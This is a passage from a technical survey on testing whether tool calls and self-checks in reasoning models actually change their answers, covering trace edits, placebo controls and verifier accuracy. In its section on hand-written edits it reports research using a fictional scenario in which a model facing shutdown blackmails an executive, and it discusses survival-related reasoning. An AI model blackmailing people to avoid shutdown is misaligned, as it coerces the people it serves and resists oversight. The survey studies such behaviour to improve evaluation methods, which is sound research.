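1. If the model never calls the tool, the run is "No-call".
2. If the model was saturated before its first call, or if even its best call had a Visual Evidence Gain below 0.01, the run is "Calling Without Looking".
3. If the model kept calling after it became saturated, or used up its 12 calls, the run is "Looking Without Planning".
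4. Any other run is "Calibrated".

The total accuracy gain from having the tool is then a sum over the groups:

gain = sum of (share of runs in the group × average accuracy gain in the group)

For Qwen3-VL-8B, 20.9% of runs are Calibrated, and the model scores 36.2 points higher on those questions with the tool than without it, so these runs contribute 0.209 × 36.2 = 7.6 points. The table gives each group's share of runs on V*, with its contribution in points in brackets.

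| Model | No-call | Calling Without Looking | Looking Without Planning | Calibrated | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% (0.0) | 72.8% (−0.5) | 0.0% (0.0) | 7.9% (+0.5) | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% (−0.2) | 58.6% (+2.0) | 4.2% (−0.9) | 24.1% (+3.5) | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% (−0.5) | 70.7% (−0.2) | 3.1% (−0.1) | 20.9% (+7.6) | +6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% (−0.3) | 34.6% (+1.9) | 9.9% (+0.6) | 45.0% (+3.3) | +5.5 |

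In the three models that gained from the tool, a minority of runs provided most of the gain. The gain was highly concentrated in Qwen3-VL-8B and only modestly so in Mini-o3, where 45% of the runs provided 60% of it. The V* gains involve few questions, since 6.9 points is 13 questions out of 191. But the result held on the 800 questions of HR-Bench-4K, where Calibrated runs provided 4.4 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 5.0 points and 3.4 of Mini-o3's 4.8.

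Part of this concentration follows from the definitions. A run can be Calibrated only if the model wasn't yet sure of the right answer and at least one crop moved it towards that answer, so these are the runs where the tool is most likely to help. The definitions also put some runs in the wrong group. If a model makes one call and the crop pushes it strongly towards a wrong option, its best gain is below 0.01, so the run counts as Calling Without Looking even though the image changed the answer. About 11 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 56 unsaturated first calls were harmful in this way.

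The groups differ in their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that the reasoning before the call already stated the final answer in about 58% of Calling Without Looking runs and 28% of Calibrated ones.

### Questions the model could solve anyway

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, studied Thyme and DeepEyesV2 (a later version of DeepEyes), two agents that write code to edit images and do calculations. They ran both on 15 benchmarks covering detailed photographs, text in images, charts and mathematics, then ran them again with a prompt that forbade code. The results below cover only the questions on which the agent had called its tool.

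| | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tool call | 28,144 | 804 |
| Right with and without the tool | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without the tool | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with the tool | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without the tool | 9.4% | 4.0% |

As in the ToolGate measurement, help and harm nearly cancel, with a net effect of −0.1 points for DeepEyesV2 and +0.5 for Thyme.

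To assess what the tool's output contributed, the researchers had Qwen3-VL-30B read each trace and judge whether the output was new, whether it was correct, and whether the model used it. Output that was at least partly correct but mainly repeated what the model had already concluded counted as "redundant confirmation". Output that was new, correct and properly used counted as a "genuine contribution". The researchers told the judge that new information should be rare, and that code which only redisplays the original picture adds none.

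For DeepEyesV2, redundant confirmation was the most common label on images of text (63.6%), charts (56.6%) and mathematics (47.7%). On detailed photographs, most calls failed or contributed nothing. Thyme's calls mostly counted as genuine contributions, but it called its tool on so few questions that some of its figures are based on only a handful of cases.

The judge's favourable labels were a poor indicator of whether the agent needed the tool. Without tools, DeepEyesV2 still solved 59.7% of the questions labelled as genuine contributions, and Thyme solved 79.4%. These rates are close to the 61.7% and 75.3% that the table above implies for all the questions on which they had called a tool, though the comparison is approximate because the mix of tasks differs between the two sets. The label seems to identify calls that look informative in the text, whether or not they changed the outcome.

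In a further test, Guo, Yu and colleagues edited finished traces to either blank the tool's result or remove the call, then had the model answer again. On detailed photographs, DeepEyesV2 with blank results and the full agent were both right or both wrong on 90.0% of questions. With the results but no calls, the figure was 82.8%, about the same as with no tool at all. This is another sign that making a call can affect answers more than what the tool returns.

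### What these tests can miss

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where forced answers are easy to collect and compare. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so some changes from wrong to right are luck. For questions with free-form answers, Wang and colleagues replace the gap with the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of the correct answer. The three models showed broadly similar patterns on this measure. However, it has no upper or lower limit that would make a fixed threshold meaningful, so the researchers don't use the saturation rule or the four groups for these questions.

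Many commercial models don't expose the token probabilities that Visual Evidence Gain needs, so for those models the tester can at best compare forced answers.

A more serious limit is that a call's effect may appear only several steps later. Suppose the model has written 359 for the pencil problem and runs a program that prints only 17 × 24, which is 408. A one-token answer leaves no room to subtract 39, so the forced answer may still be 359, even though the model would have reached 369 on its next line. With images, a wide crop may show where a sign is and a second crop may make it readable, but the test attributes the whole effect to the second crop.

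Liu, Song and colleagues define the true value of a call as the chance of a right final answer if the tool runs, minus the chance if the agent skips it. A finished run shows only one of these outcomes, but a tester can estimate both chances by having the model finish the run, say, 20 times with the call and 20 times without it. Because this takes 40 runs per call, the tester would probably use a random sample of calls, including some that showed no immediate effect.

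The figures may also not apply to other tools. *To Call or Not to Call* compared GPT-OSS-120B's descriptions of 500 people, places and other subjects with and without web search, and grouped their factual scores into low, middle and high bands. With search, the score moved to a higher band for 31% of subjects, moved to a lower one for 11% and stayed in the same band for 58%. Search had a much better balance of gains and losses than the image tools, probably because a model can't work out an unknown fact by looking harder at the question.

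### Whether outcome rewards cause idle calls

Wang and colleagues suggest that outcome-based reinforcement learning causes these idle calls, because it rewards useful and idle calls equally when the answer is right. They didn't train any models to test this hypothesis.

The strongest evidence that the reward causes extra tool calls is that calls rise during training. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the ReTool recipe and found that tool-calling turns rose from 2.2 to 6.8. But this doesn't show that the reward caused the rise, because calls might also have risen under a different reward.

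Other results point the opposite way. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for accuracy stayed near one call per question. A model that had first been rewarded for tool use made three to five calls, even after those rewards stopped. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) tried the reward scheme used for DeepEyes, which adds a bonus for successful tool use to the reward for a right answer. The share of runs with a call rose from about 20% to 100%, but accuracy rose only modestly. DeepEyes had the most idle calls of the models Wang and colleagues sorted, but it apparently wasn't trained on outcomes alone, so the bonus could explain those calls at least as well as the outcome reward could.

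Ma and colleagues came closest to a proper comparison. They trained models on the same budget without the tool, with the tool and outcome rewards only, and with the tool and an extra 0.1 reward for right answers that used it. The bonus changed how the models called the tool, but training mainly made the tool less harmful under both rewards. They didn't measure whether individual tool results affected the answers, so the experiment doesn't show which reward produced more idle calls.

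A direct test would start several training runs from the same model, with the same data, tool and number of steps, and vary only the reward:

- **Outcome only:** a reward for a right final answer.
- **Outcome plus a calling bonus:** an extra reward for right answers that used the tool.
- **Outcome plus credit for each call:** an extra reward when a result improves the forced answer, as in *TACO*.

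Each version needs several random seeds. The tester should measure Visual Evidence Gain in the starting model as well as the trained ones, because the model may have learned idle calls by imitating example traces before reinforcement learning began. If the hypothesis is right, idle calls should become more common under the outcome-only reward than in the starting model, and less common when each call is credited separately. Training with the calling bonus would test whether rewarding calls directly makes the problem worse. The tester should also replace single tool results and compare the final answers of complete runs, to avoid favouring a model trained on forced answers.

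## False readings from edited traces, and the controls that expose them

All these tests compare an edited run with an unedited one and attribute the difference to the edit. Other causes can produce the same difference or hide one that the edit caused. Most of the controls need only extra runs, but the tester has to plan them before starting.

### Unedited runs that disagree

A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same starting text can lead to different answers. Suppose that after some line in the pencil trace the model ends at 369 in 80% of runs and at 359 in the other 20%. Two unedited runs agree if both end at 369 (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both end at 359 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). They therefore disagree 32% of the time. In general,

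noise floor = 1 − (sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers)

When a tester deletes a check, the answer can differ from the unedited run's in 35% of cases even if the deletion lowers the share of runs ending at 369 only from 80% to 75%. The 35% flip rate would make the check look more important than it is.

Noise raises the flip rate even when the edit is harmless. It doesn't bias the measured accuracy, but it makes the measurement less precise. The usual sign of noise is that answers change from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. In this example, each change would occur in 16% of pairs of unedited runs.

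Wang and colleagues measured how much their image models' accuracy varied between runs. Over four repeats of the V* test with different random seeds, accuracy with the tool had a standard deviation of 0.6 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 1.8 points for Mini-o3. Runs with corrupted results varied more. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30.4%, 36.1% and 28.8% in three runs with random crops, so its score of 28.8% with images of pure noise doesn't show that noise is worse than a random crop. Chance also affected how they sorted runs. Runs sorted as Calling Without Looking added about 2 points to the gains of both Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-4B, which Wang and colleagues attribute to taking the answers with and without the tool from separate runs.

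The control is to rerun the model from the same point without the edit. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which looks for the step at which an agent went wrong, includes this control in its score. It repeats the agent's recorded actions up to a chosen step and verifies that the environment returns the same responses. It then substitutes a different action and lets the agent finish the task. It subtracts the outcome of a run in which the agent takes its original action at that step and continues afresh. Without the subtraction, the substitute action would get credit even when the agent would have succeeded on a second attempt with its original action.

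Even if the model always chooses its most probable token, a trivial edit can change its answer by tipping the choice between two tokens that are almost tied. Exact repeats of the unedited trace won't reveal this sensitivity, because they will usually agree and make the noise floor look like zero. The tester therefore needs a harmless edit as the comparison.

### Edits the model would never have written

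A tester who writes a replacement step by hand may produce a sentence that the model would never write at that point. *Thought Branches* tested whether this matters, using a fictional scenario in which a model that handles a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and can blackmail the executive responsible. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They compared four sources for these sentences:

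- sentences they wrote themselves
- sentences from other models' traces
- sentences that the same model wrote in a different context
- sentences that the same model wrote when they restarted it at that exact point, keeping only those with the intended meaning

Resampled sentences, the last source, had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail entirely. The other three sources produced small, unstable changes clustered around zero. The model continued as if the sentence had not been inserted after 24.5% to 27.6% of the artificial insertions, compared with 11.4% of the resampled ones. In a second scenario, about whistleblowing, it did so after 14.0% to 25.7% of the artificial insertions and 7.1% of the resampled ones.

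An artificial edit can make a step look less important than it is. When this happens, the model continues as if the new sentence weren't there, or soon reverses it. To control for this, the tester can let the model write the replacement. This can take many attempts when the tester wants a specific mistake. If the model would write a wrong recheck only twice in 100 attempts, the tester needs about 50 attempts for each usable one.

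The size of the difference may not carry over to other tests. All the starting traces in the blackmail scenario ended in blackmail, so the blackmail rate could fall much more than it could rise. Resampled sentences also depend on the line just before them, so they may be more specific than a general expression of doubt.

On mathematics problems, by contrast, the model ignored 32.3% of the resampled sentences and only 9.2% of the handwritten ones. The resampled sentences still scored slightly higher for how much they changed the text that followed (3.84 against 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5). *Thought Branches* suggests that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Most tests of checking use mathematics, so hand-edited numbers are probably a smaller problem for them than the blackmail results imply.

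When resampling every step would take too much compute, a tester can resample some steps and check whether a less compute-intensive method agrees. Bogdan and colleagues did this for a method that blocks the model's attention to one sentence, which might put the model into a state it never normally reaches. The method's measured effects on later sentences correlated positively with the resampling results in 19 of 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences close together. The researchers consider this substantial given the noise in resampling, but the correlation is too weak to justify relying on the method to judge a single step.

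### Deleted steps that come back

Suppose a model first reaches 359 on a problem whose correct answer is 369. With its recheck in place, 90 of 100 continuations end at 369. When the tester deletes the recheck and runs 100 new continuations, 62 end at 369, so the recheck seems to raise accuracy by 28 points. But in 60 of those runs the model wrote another recheck a few lines later, and 54 of the 60 ended at 369. Of the 40 runs without a recheck, 8 ended at 369, or 20%. Accuracy with the original recheck in place is 70 points higher than in those 40 runs.

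A single deletion therefore understates the effect of any step that the model tends to write again. *Thought Branches* measures this tendency, which it calls resilience:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and have the model continue.
2. Search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one.
3. If the two are similar enough, cut just before the new sentence and continue again.
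4. Stop when no similar sentence appears, and count how many rounds the idea survived.

The paper then recalculates each sentence's importance using only the runs in which its content never reappears. In the blackmail scenario, statements about the model's own survival lasted only about one to four rounds, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision (a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Planning sentences had more effect. Under the ordinary measure, which makes one cut, all the categories had appeared roughly equal.

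Keeping only the runs without the idea introduces a selection problem. In the pencil example, the 40 runs without a recheck may differ from the other 60, perhaps because their working looked cleaner and gave the model less reason to recheck. It is safer to cut each of the 60 runs before its new recheck and regenerate from there, repeating until no rechecks remain. All 100 runs then count towards the result.

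### Later text that carries the real result

To save compute, a tester may use replay, which means changing a tool result in the middle of a finished trace and asking the model for the answer again. In the pencil trace, the tester could change the program's output from 369 to 393 but leave the next line, "The code confirms it. The answer is 369." If the model answers 369, it may have copied that line.

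The leak is harder to see when the later text doesn't state the answer. After looking at an enlarged image, an agent may describe what it saw or use it to choose the next crop. This is why Wang and colleagues corrupted images during the run instead of replaying finished traces. They also considered replaying only the crop positions, but then the model couldn't have changed its later calls in response to the corrupted images.

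They still see replay as a useful stress test, though not as a clean diagnostic. If the answer changes even though the old text still supports the real result, the model must depend heavily on that result. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the result or recovered it from the later text. Guo, Yu and colleagues blanked the tool results in finished traces, and DeepEyesV2's answers mostly stayed as good as before. That finding is ambiguous in the same way if the agent's later reasoning stayed in the trace.

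A sign of leakage is a final answer that agrees with a result the trace no longer shows. The control is to delete everything after the altered result and have the model write the rest again. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this with search agents by removing one document from a list of ten results, keeping the recorded steps before that point and rerunning the agent from there. It attributes any change in the agent's behavior to the missing document. This is valid only if the agent would repeat its original behavior when rerun with all ten documents, so a rerun without the edit is still necessary.

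Text before the edit can also contain the result. If the model ran the same program twice, changing only the second output leaves the real value in the first. The tester should search the earlier tool results for the real value and change it wherever it appears.

### The cue that forces an answer

When a cue forces an answer from a model that would normally reason for another page, the model has to guess, and its guess may be less accurate than its reasoning so far would allow. This loss of accuracy is probably largest early in a trace, so it makes later checks look more useful than they are. A cue that leaves room for more reasoning makes them look less useful than they are.

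One sign of a false reading is that a useless tool result appears to improve the forced answer, as random crops did for DeepEyes. Another is that the forced answer at the natural end of a trace differs from the model's own final answer. Suppose a model's own answers are right 90% of the time, but only 85% are right when the tester cuts the trace where the reasoning ended and adds the cue. The cue alone then lowers accuracy by 5 points, and it may lower it more at earlier cuts.

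Using the same words at every cut isn't enough, because they can disrupt the model more at one cut than at another. Visual Evidence Gain avoids this problem by comparing two versions of the trace at the same cut. Wang and colleagues argue that this measure reflects normal behaviour because it uses the same probabilities the model would use to choose an option letter if it had reached that point itself.

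Forced answers can also miss steps that affect the final answer only through later reasoning. A tester can use forced answers to screen many steps with little compute, then confirm the interesting ones by resampling.

### Edits that would have the same effect anywhere

Deleting a check shortens the trace and breaks its flow, which may lower accuracy regardless of the check's content. Suppose deleting a check lowers accuracy from 80% to 60%. The tester then makes placebo edits, deleting other nearby sentences of the same length one at a time, and accuracy falls from 80% to 72% on average, so only 12 of the 20 points come from something specific to the check. Without the placebo edits, the tester would overestimate the check's effect.

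Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, apply the same control to a model's internal activations. They run a model on a prompt that contains reasoning and on one that doesn't. At one layer of the model, they replace the activations for the reasoning tokens with activations from the run without reasoning, and measure how far the log-probability of a reference answer falls. For the placebo, they make the same replacement at an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning, averaged over several draws (eight by default). Their index for each layer is

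index = (drop for reasoning − drop for placebo) / (drop for reasoning + drop for placebo)

The index is the difference between the two drops in log-probability divided by their sum, but it is zero if the placebo causes the larger drop or if both drops are tiny. If replacing the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 1.2 and the placebo lowers it by 0.4, the index is 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5. If both lower it by 1.2, the index is zero, although without the placebo comparison the reasoning would have seemed to matter a great deal.

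On 20 questions that need several facts to answer, the index averaged over layers ranged from 0.000 for Qwen3-4B to 0.123 for a small Phi model. On 20 school word problems given to an older conversational model, it was zero on five problems and reached 0.868 on another. Both samples are very small, and the prompts supplied the reasoning instead of the models. The index can also miss reasoning that the model uses, because the model may have copied the information to other positions by the layer being tested.

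The choice of placebo can also hide a real effect. In arithmetic prompts that contain little besides the question, the reasoning and the answer line, replacing activations outside the reasoning may remove something the model needs. Subtracting that damage from the measured effect would make the effect seem smaller or absent. A placebo for a text edit should therefore match the edit's length and be in a similar position, but leave the question and the stated answers unchanged.

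A tester who uses software to write the edits also needs a placebo edit from the same software. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) had an image editor redraw pictures with an instruction to preserve their content. In some examples, a comparison still detected changes in regions such as a curtain or a window. A tester who uses a language model to rewrite a check can likewise ask it to paraphrase the check without changing the meaning. The paraphrase may have an effect of its own, as the supposedly harmless paraphrases in von Recum and colleagues' experiment did.

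### Models that notice the edit

A model may change its behaviour because it suspects tampering. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how well recent reasoning models notice edits to their own reasoning and to reasoning from other models. The models detected edits with only very modest accuracy and struggled to identify what had changed. They did about as well with other models' text as with their own.

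This is somewhat reassuring for tests that edit reasoning, but a model might react to an odd sentence without being able to report that someone had changed it. The results also don't cover tool outputs, where a mismatch can be much more obvious, as it was to some of Wang and colleagues' image models. How strongly they reacted depended on the kind of corruption. Qwen3-VL-8B made 1.1 calls per question with real crops, 4.5 with black images and 7.2 with noise.

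If a model detects that a tool result is faulty, its response can bias the test in either direction. If it answers from other evidence, it will seem to ignore the tool, even if it would have used a believable result. If it keeps retrying until it reaches the call limit, it will seem to depend on the tool more than it does.

The signs that a model has noticed an edit are remarks about errors or technical problems, and extra tool calls after the edit. The tester should use plausible false results and count these signs in the edited, placebo and unedited runs. Dropping the runs in which the model noticed is a mistake, because the remaining runs would mostly be those in which it was easiest to fool.

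Warning the model about edits doesn't give a neutral test either. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) told models that someone might have altered their written working and that they should follow it anyway. With the strongest version of this instruction, Qwen-3 8B followed its working more often when grading chemistry answers (from 52% to 63% of cases) but less often when checking facts (from 31% to 21%). Llama-3.1 8B, the other model they tested, followed its working less often when grading chemistry answers and more often when checking facts.

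### Steps the model can't carry out

A model may use an edited step and still get the next one wrong. If the tester changes 408 to 418 in the pencil trace, a model that uses the new number should answer 379. A weak model might make a subtraction error and answer 389. The tester would then wrongly record that the model didn't follow the edit.

Somov and colleagues studied this with 12 models and four tasks in which written working determines the answer by a fixed rule. In the chemistry task, the model marks each item of a grading scheme true or false, and the marks add up to the grade. The researchers changed some of the marks and asked for the grade again. They compared two rates:

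- how often the model's grade matched its own marks before the edit
- how often it matched both before and after the edit

The difference between the two is the faithfulness gap. Averaged over the models, it was about 18 points for chemistry grading, 24 for fact-checking and 24 for predicting a program's output. For checking statements against tables it was only 7.

Somov and colleagues then had the model pass its working to an external tool, which applied the rule exactly to produce the answer. In tests of eight models on all four tasks, most of the gaps fell below 3 points. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty in applying the rule. Two of the smaller models still had large gaps in chemistry grading (26 and 18 points), apparently because they struggled to write a correct tool call.

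The tool also changes what the test measures. Its output counts as the model's decision, so the model passes if it copies the edited marks into the call, even if it wouldn't have used them in its own judgement. The fact-checking task is a clear example. Each claim has only one to seven yes-or-no questions, so applying the rule should be fairly easy, and Somov and colleagues suggest that models were reluctant to revise a verdict once they had chosen it. The tool reduced the gap to 3 points or less, probably because the model no longer decided the verdict itself. The size of that improvement is uncertain, because the paper gives the original gap for Qwen-3 8B as 41 points in one place and 63 in another.

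A similar problem arose in the program task, where the largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an answer that matched its working 74% of the time, but matched it both before and after an edit only 16% of the time. Somov and colleagues think that models skilled at code ignored the altered working and ran the program themselves from its source. Requiring them to pass the working to a tool prevented this.

A tester can use the answers after the edit to tell whether the model ignored the edit or was unable to use it correctly. If the model returns its old answer, it probably ignored or rejected the edit. If its answer matches neither the old one nor the one the edit implies, it probably tried to use the edit and made a mistake. Asking the next step as a separate question, such as "What is 418 − 39?", shows whether the model can do that step at all. If a model often contradicts its own working even before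 any edit, a tester can't learn much from the test about how the model uses that working.

### Cases chosen by how they ended

Researchers often test only traces that ended with the right answer, because those are easier to interpret. This can remove exactly the cases that a test of checking needs. Suppose 1,000 traces each contain one check:

| Before the check | After the check | Traces |
|---|---|---|
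| Right | Right | 680 |
| Wrong | Right | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 220 |

Across 1,000 traces, the check corrects 60 wrong answers and makes 40 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 2 points. A tester who keeps only the 740 traces that ended right finds 60 corrections and no harms, and concludes that the check can only help. A tester who keeps only the 260 that ended wrong finds 40 harms and no corrections. Keeping only traces whose first answer was right also removes every correction, leaving 40 harms in 720 traces. Kang and colleagues found that 0.5% of answers changed when they cut a trace, and this figure has a similar weakness.

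Selecting traces that reached the correct answer also distorts a comparison between an edited run and the original one. If a model solves a problem 80% of the time and the tester keeps a trace that solved it, a fresh run from the start will fail 20% of the time even without an edit. The tester would see accuracy fall by 20 points and blame the edit. Comparing edited runs with fresh unedited runs removes this error.

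The same problem may affect another of Somov and colleagues' findings, that models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. The researchers could introduce errors only where the model's working had been right, and correct errors only where it had been wrong. The problems with wrong working were probably harder, which could account for some of the difference, though models may also be easier to mislead than to correct.

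The remedy is to choose cases using only information from before the check, and to report all four outcomes. A tester who wants problems of medium difficulty should select them using separate runs. Bogdan and colleagues chose their ten problems this way, by running the model ten times on each of 1,000 candidates. They used one correct and one incorrect trace per problem, which keeps both kinds of ending. Because that split is equal by design, overall rates of correction and harm have to come from a sample that hasn't been balanced in this way.

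### Threats, symptoms and controls

| Threat | Usual bias | Symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Too many answer flips | Corrections and harms are about equally common | Fresh unedited runs from the same point |
| Edit the model would not write | Effect too small | The model ignores or overrides the new text | Have the model write the replacement |
| Deleted step returns | Effect too small | The same idea appears later in the trace | Cut again until the idea stays away |
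| Leakage in replay | Effect too small | The answer matches a result that the trace no longer shows | Rewrite everything after the altered result |
| Forced-answer cue | Either way | A useless result improves the answer, or the cue changes the final answer | Compare two versions at the same cut, then let the model finish normally |
| Any edit would do the same | Effect too large | Edits to other sentences have a similar effect | Placebo edits of similar length and position, averaged over several choices |
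| Model notices the edit | Either way | Remarks about faults, or extra tool calls | Plausible false results, with every run kept |
| Model can't carry out the step | Effect too small | The answer matches neither the old value nor the one the edit implies | Test the step separately or give it to a tool |
| Cases chosen by outcome | Hides harms or corrections | One kind of change never appears | Choose cases before seeing how they end, and report all four outcomes |

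## Finding out why a check changed nothing

Even after a tester rules out false readings, a check may turn out to have changed nothing. The answer may have needed no correction, or the model may have missed an error or failed to fix one. The table lists five possible reasons in the order a tester can rule them out, using the pencil problem as an example. The right answer is 369, and the model first answers 359 in every row except the top one.

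| Reason | In the pencil problem | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The first answer was already right | 369 stays 369 | Compare the first answer with the known one |
| The check repeated the original error | The model gets 398 for 17 × 24 again, or runs `print(398 - 39)` | Have the model check the answer without seeing its earlier working |
| The check was too weak to expose the error | The model confirms that 359 is a whole number below 408 | Apply the same check to 369 and see whether the result differs |
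| The check exposed the error, but the model kept its answer | The program prints 369 and the model answers 359 | Compare the check's result with the final answer |
| The model saw the error but couldn't repair it | The model writes that 359 is wrong, then gives 359 again or 379 | Tell the model that 359 is wrong and count how often its next answer is right |

### Detection times repair

A correction needs a wrong answer, a check that detects the error and a model that then repairs it. A harm needs a right answer, a false alarm (a check that seems to find an error where there is none) and a model that then abandons the right answer:

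corrections = wrong answers × d × r

harms = right answers × f × q

Here d is the chance of detecting an error, r the chance of repairing a detected error, f the chance of a false alarm, and q the chance of abandoning a right answer after a false alarm. In the accuracy identity, d × r is the repair rate and f × q is the spoiling rate.

Suppose a model detects half of its errors and repairs 40% of those it detects. It raises a false alarm on 10% of its right answers and abandons half of those. On 1,000 problems:

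| Right first answers | Corrections | Harms | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 80 | 600 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 30 | +50 |
| 800 | 200 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 40 | 800 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 40 | 0 |
| 900 | 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 | 900 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 45 | −25 |

The checking is equally good in every row. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect and notes that it matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. The net gain is zero when the share of right first answers equals

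break-even share = (d × r) / (d × r + f × q)

which is 0.20 / 0.25 = 80% here. Halving the false alarms would raise it to 89%.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports results for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three hard question sets. One correction method repaired 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones, and another repaired 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%. At these rates, the repaired and spoiled answers would cancel out if 84% of the model's first answers were right under the first method, or 91% under the second. The true break-even shares are probably lower, because a model that accurate would have errors that are harder to repair.

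If the rates stayed constant, repeated checking would move accuracy towards the break-even share, whether it started above or below. In the example, a model that starts at 90% would fall to 87.5% after one check and 85.6% after two, and one that starts at 60% would rise to 65% and then 69%. *Correction and Corruption* (2026), which uses the same pair of rates to audit self-revision, cites a similar model of repeated revision.

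### How accurate a verifier has to be

Yu, Xia and colleagues, whose tiny models retry any step they judge wrong, proved a result that seems more optimistic. Suppose a problem takes n steps, and each step the model proposes is right with probability μ. The verifier, which judges the steps, can make two kinds of error:

- e₋ is the chance of rejecting a right step.
- e₊ is the chance of accepting a wrong step.

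Without checking, the model solves the problem with probability μⁿ. With checking, it keeps trying until it accepts a step, so

P(accepted step is right) = μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

This is greater than μ exactly when e₋ + e₊ is less than 1, and equal to μ when the sum is 1. By the theorem, then, checking is at least as accurate as not checking if and only if e₋ + e₊ ≤ 1. A verifier that rejects steps at random always has a sum of 1 (if it rejects 30% of steps, e₋ = 0.3 and e₊ = 0.7), so any verifier better than random guessing improves accuracy.

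If a model's proposed steps are correct 80% of the time (μ = 0.8), and its check rejects 30% of correct steps (e₋ = 0.3) and accepts 20% of wrong ones (e₊ = 0.2), then an accepted step is correct with probability 0.56 / 0.60, or 93%. On a ten-step problem, checking each step and retrying the rejected ones raises accuracy from 11% to 50%, but the model has to propose about 17 steps on average to get ten accepted.

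The theorem assumes that the model can retry without limit, that every retry has the same chances of success and error as the first attempt, and that an accepted wrong step always leads to a wrong answer. Under these assumptions, a false alarm only adds time, since the model can propose the same right step again.

This explains how the theorem fits with the losses in the table above. Suppose that after any alarm the model makes a fresh attempt, which is right with probability p, just like its first attempt. Then r = p and q = 1 − p, and

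net gain per problem = (1 − p) × d × p − p × f × (1 − p) = p(1 − p)(d − f)

The gain is positive whenever detections are more likely than false alarms, however easy the problem is. This is the theorem's condition, because d = 1 − e₊ and f = e₋. In the bottom row of the table, the model abandons half of its right answers after a false alarm, whereas a fresh attempt would go wrong at most about 10% of the time. A tester who finds a net loss even though d is greater than f should therefore check whether the model treats an alarm as proof that its old answer was wrong.

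Real retries may also get worse, because a model that has just failed at a step probably doesn't handle it well. For this case, Yu, Xia and colleagues give a stricter condition that is enough to guarantee a benefit:

e₋ / [k(1 − μ)] + e₊ < 1

Here μ and e₋ are the values on the first attempt, and e₊ is the highest value that e₊ takes on any attempt. The factor k is the smallest ratio of the chance of producing and accepting a right step on one attempt to the same chance on the previous attempt. With k = 0.9 and the numbers above, the first term alone is 0.3 / 0.18 = 1.67, so the guarantee no longer holds. Checking could still help, because the condition is conservative. Even with k = 1, it is stricter than the theorem.

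Reinforcement learning did not improve these verifiers overall. In multiplication, e₋ fell but e₊ rose, so the models rejected fewer correct steps and accepted more wrong ones. Yu, Xia and colleagues suggest that rejecting correct steps used up the limited budget in training, so accepting more steps led to higher reward. If the same happens in larger models, training could make their checks more likely to confirm whatever they have written.

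### Rechecking a right answer

When a check changes nothing, the most common reason is probably that the first answer was already right, as most were in the published counts. But this doesn't explain why the model kept checking. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model forms a rough guess, or "internal bias", as soon as it reads the question, and that it reflects repeatedly if its later reasoning reaches a different answer, even when that reasoning is right.

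To estimate each model's initial guess, the researchers had three reasoning models answer each question 64 times without reasoning. They split the questions by how far these direct answers were from the model's final answer. On three sets of questions (counting letters, logic and AIME 2024), reasoning was 21% to 43% longer in the half with the larger distance. The length of the reasoning up to the first answer was about the same across the groups, which suggests that question difficulty didn't cause the difference.

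One study ran two counterfactual tests on a 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model. In one, the question was deleted from the prompt as soon as the model had stated its first answer, so the model had to continue from its own working. The reasoning after that point became 31.1% to 53.5% shorter. Accuracy fell by about half a point on the two letter-counting sets and rose by 2.1 points on the logic questions. It also rose on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, but only by one and three problems out of 30. The deletion was meant to remove the influence of the guess the model forms on reading the question, but it also stops the model from rereading the question to check whether it misunderstood. Without a placebo deletion, the test doesn't show that the guess itself caused the extra reasoning.

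The other test has better controls. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on statements that gave a right or wrong answer to particular letter-counting questions, then tested it on those questions. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on similar statements about other questions.

| Questions tested | Fine-tuning statements | Reasoning length (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess close to the final answer | Wrong, about other questions | 355.5 | 89.5% |
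| Guess close to the final answer | Wrong, about these questions | 454.9 | 83.4% |
| Guess far from the final answer | Right, about other questions | 600.8 | 67.0% |
| Guess far from the final answer | Right, about these questions | 412.1 | 76.6% |

Planting a wrong guess made the reasoning 28% longer, and planting a right one made it 31% shorter. This is good evidence that the guess affects how much the model reflects, at least on letter counting. The planted guesses also changed accuracy, so they affected the answers too.

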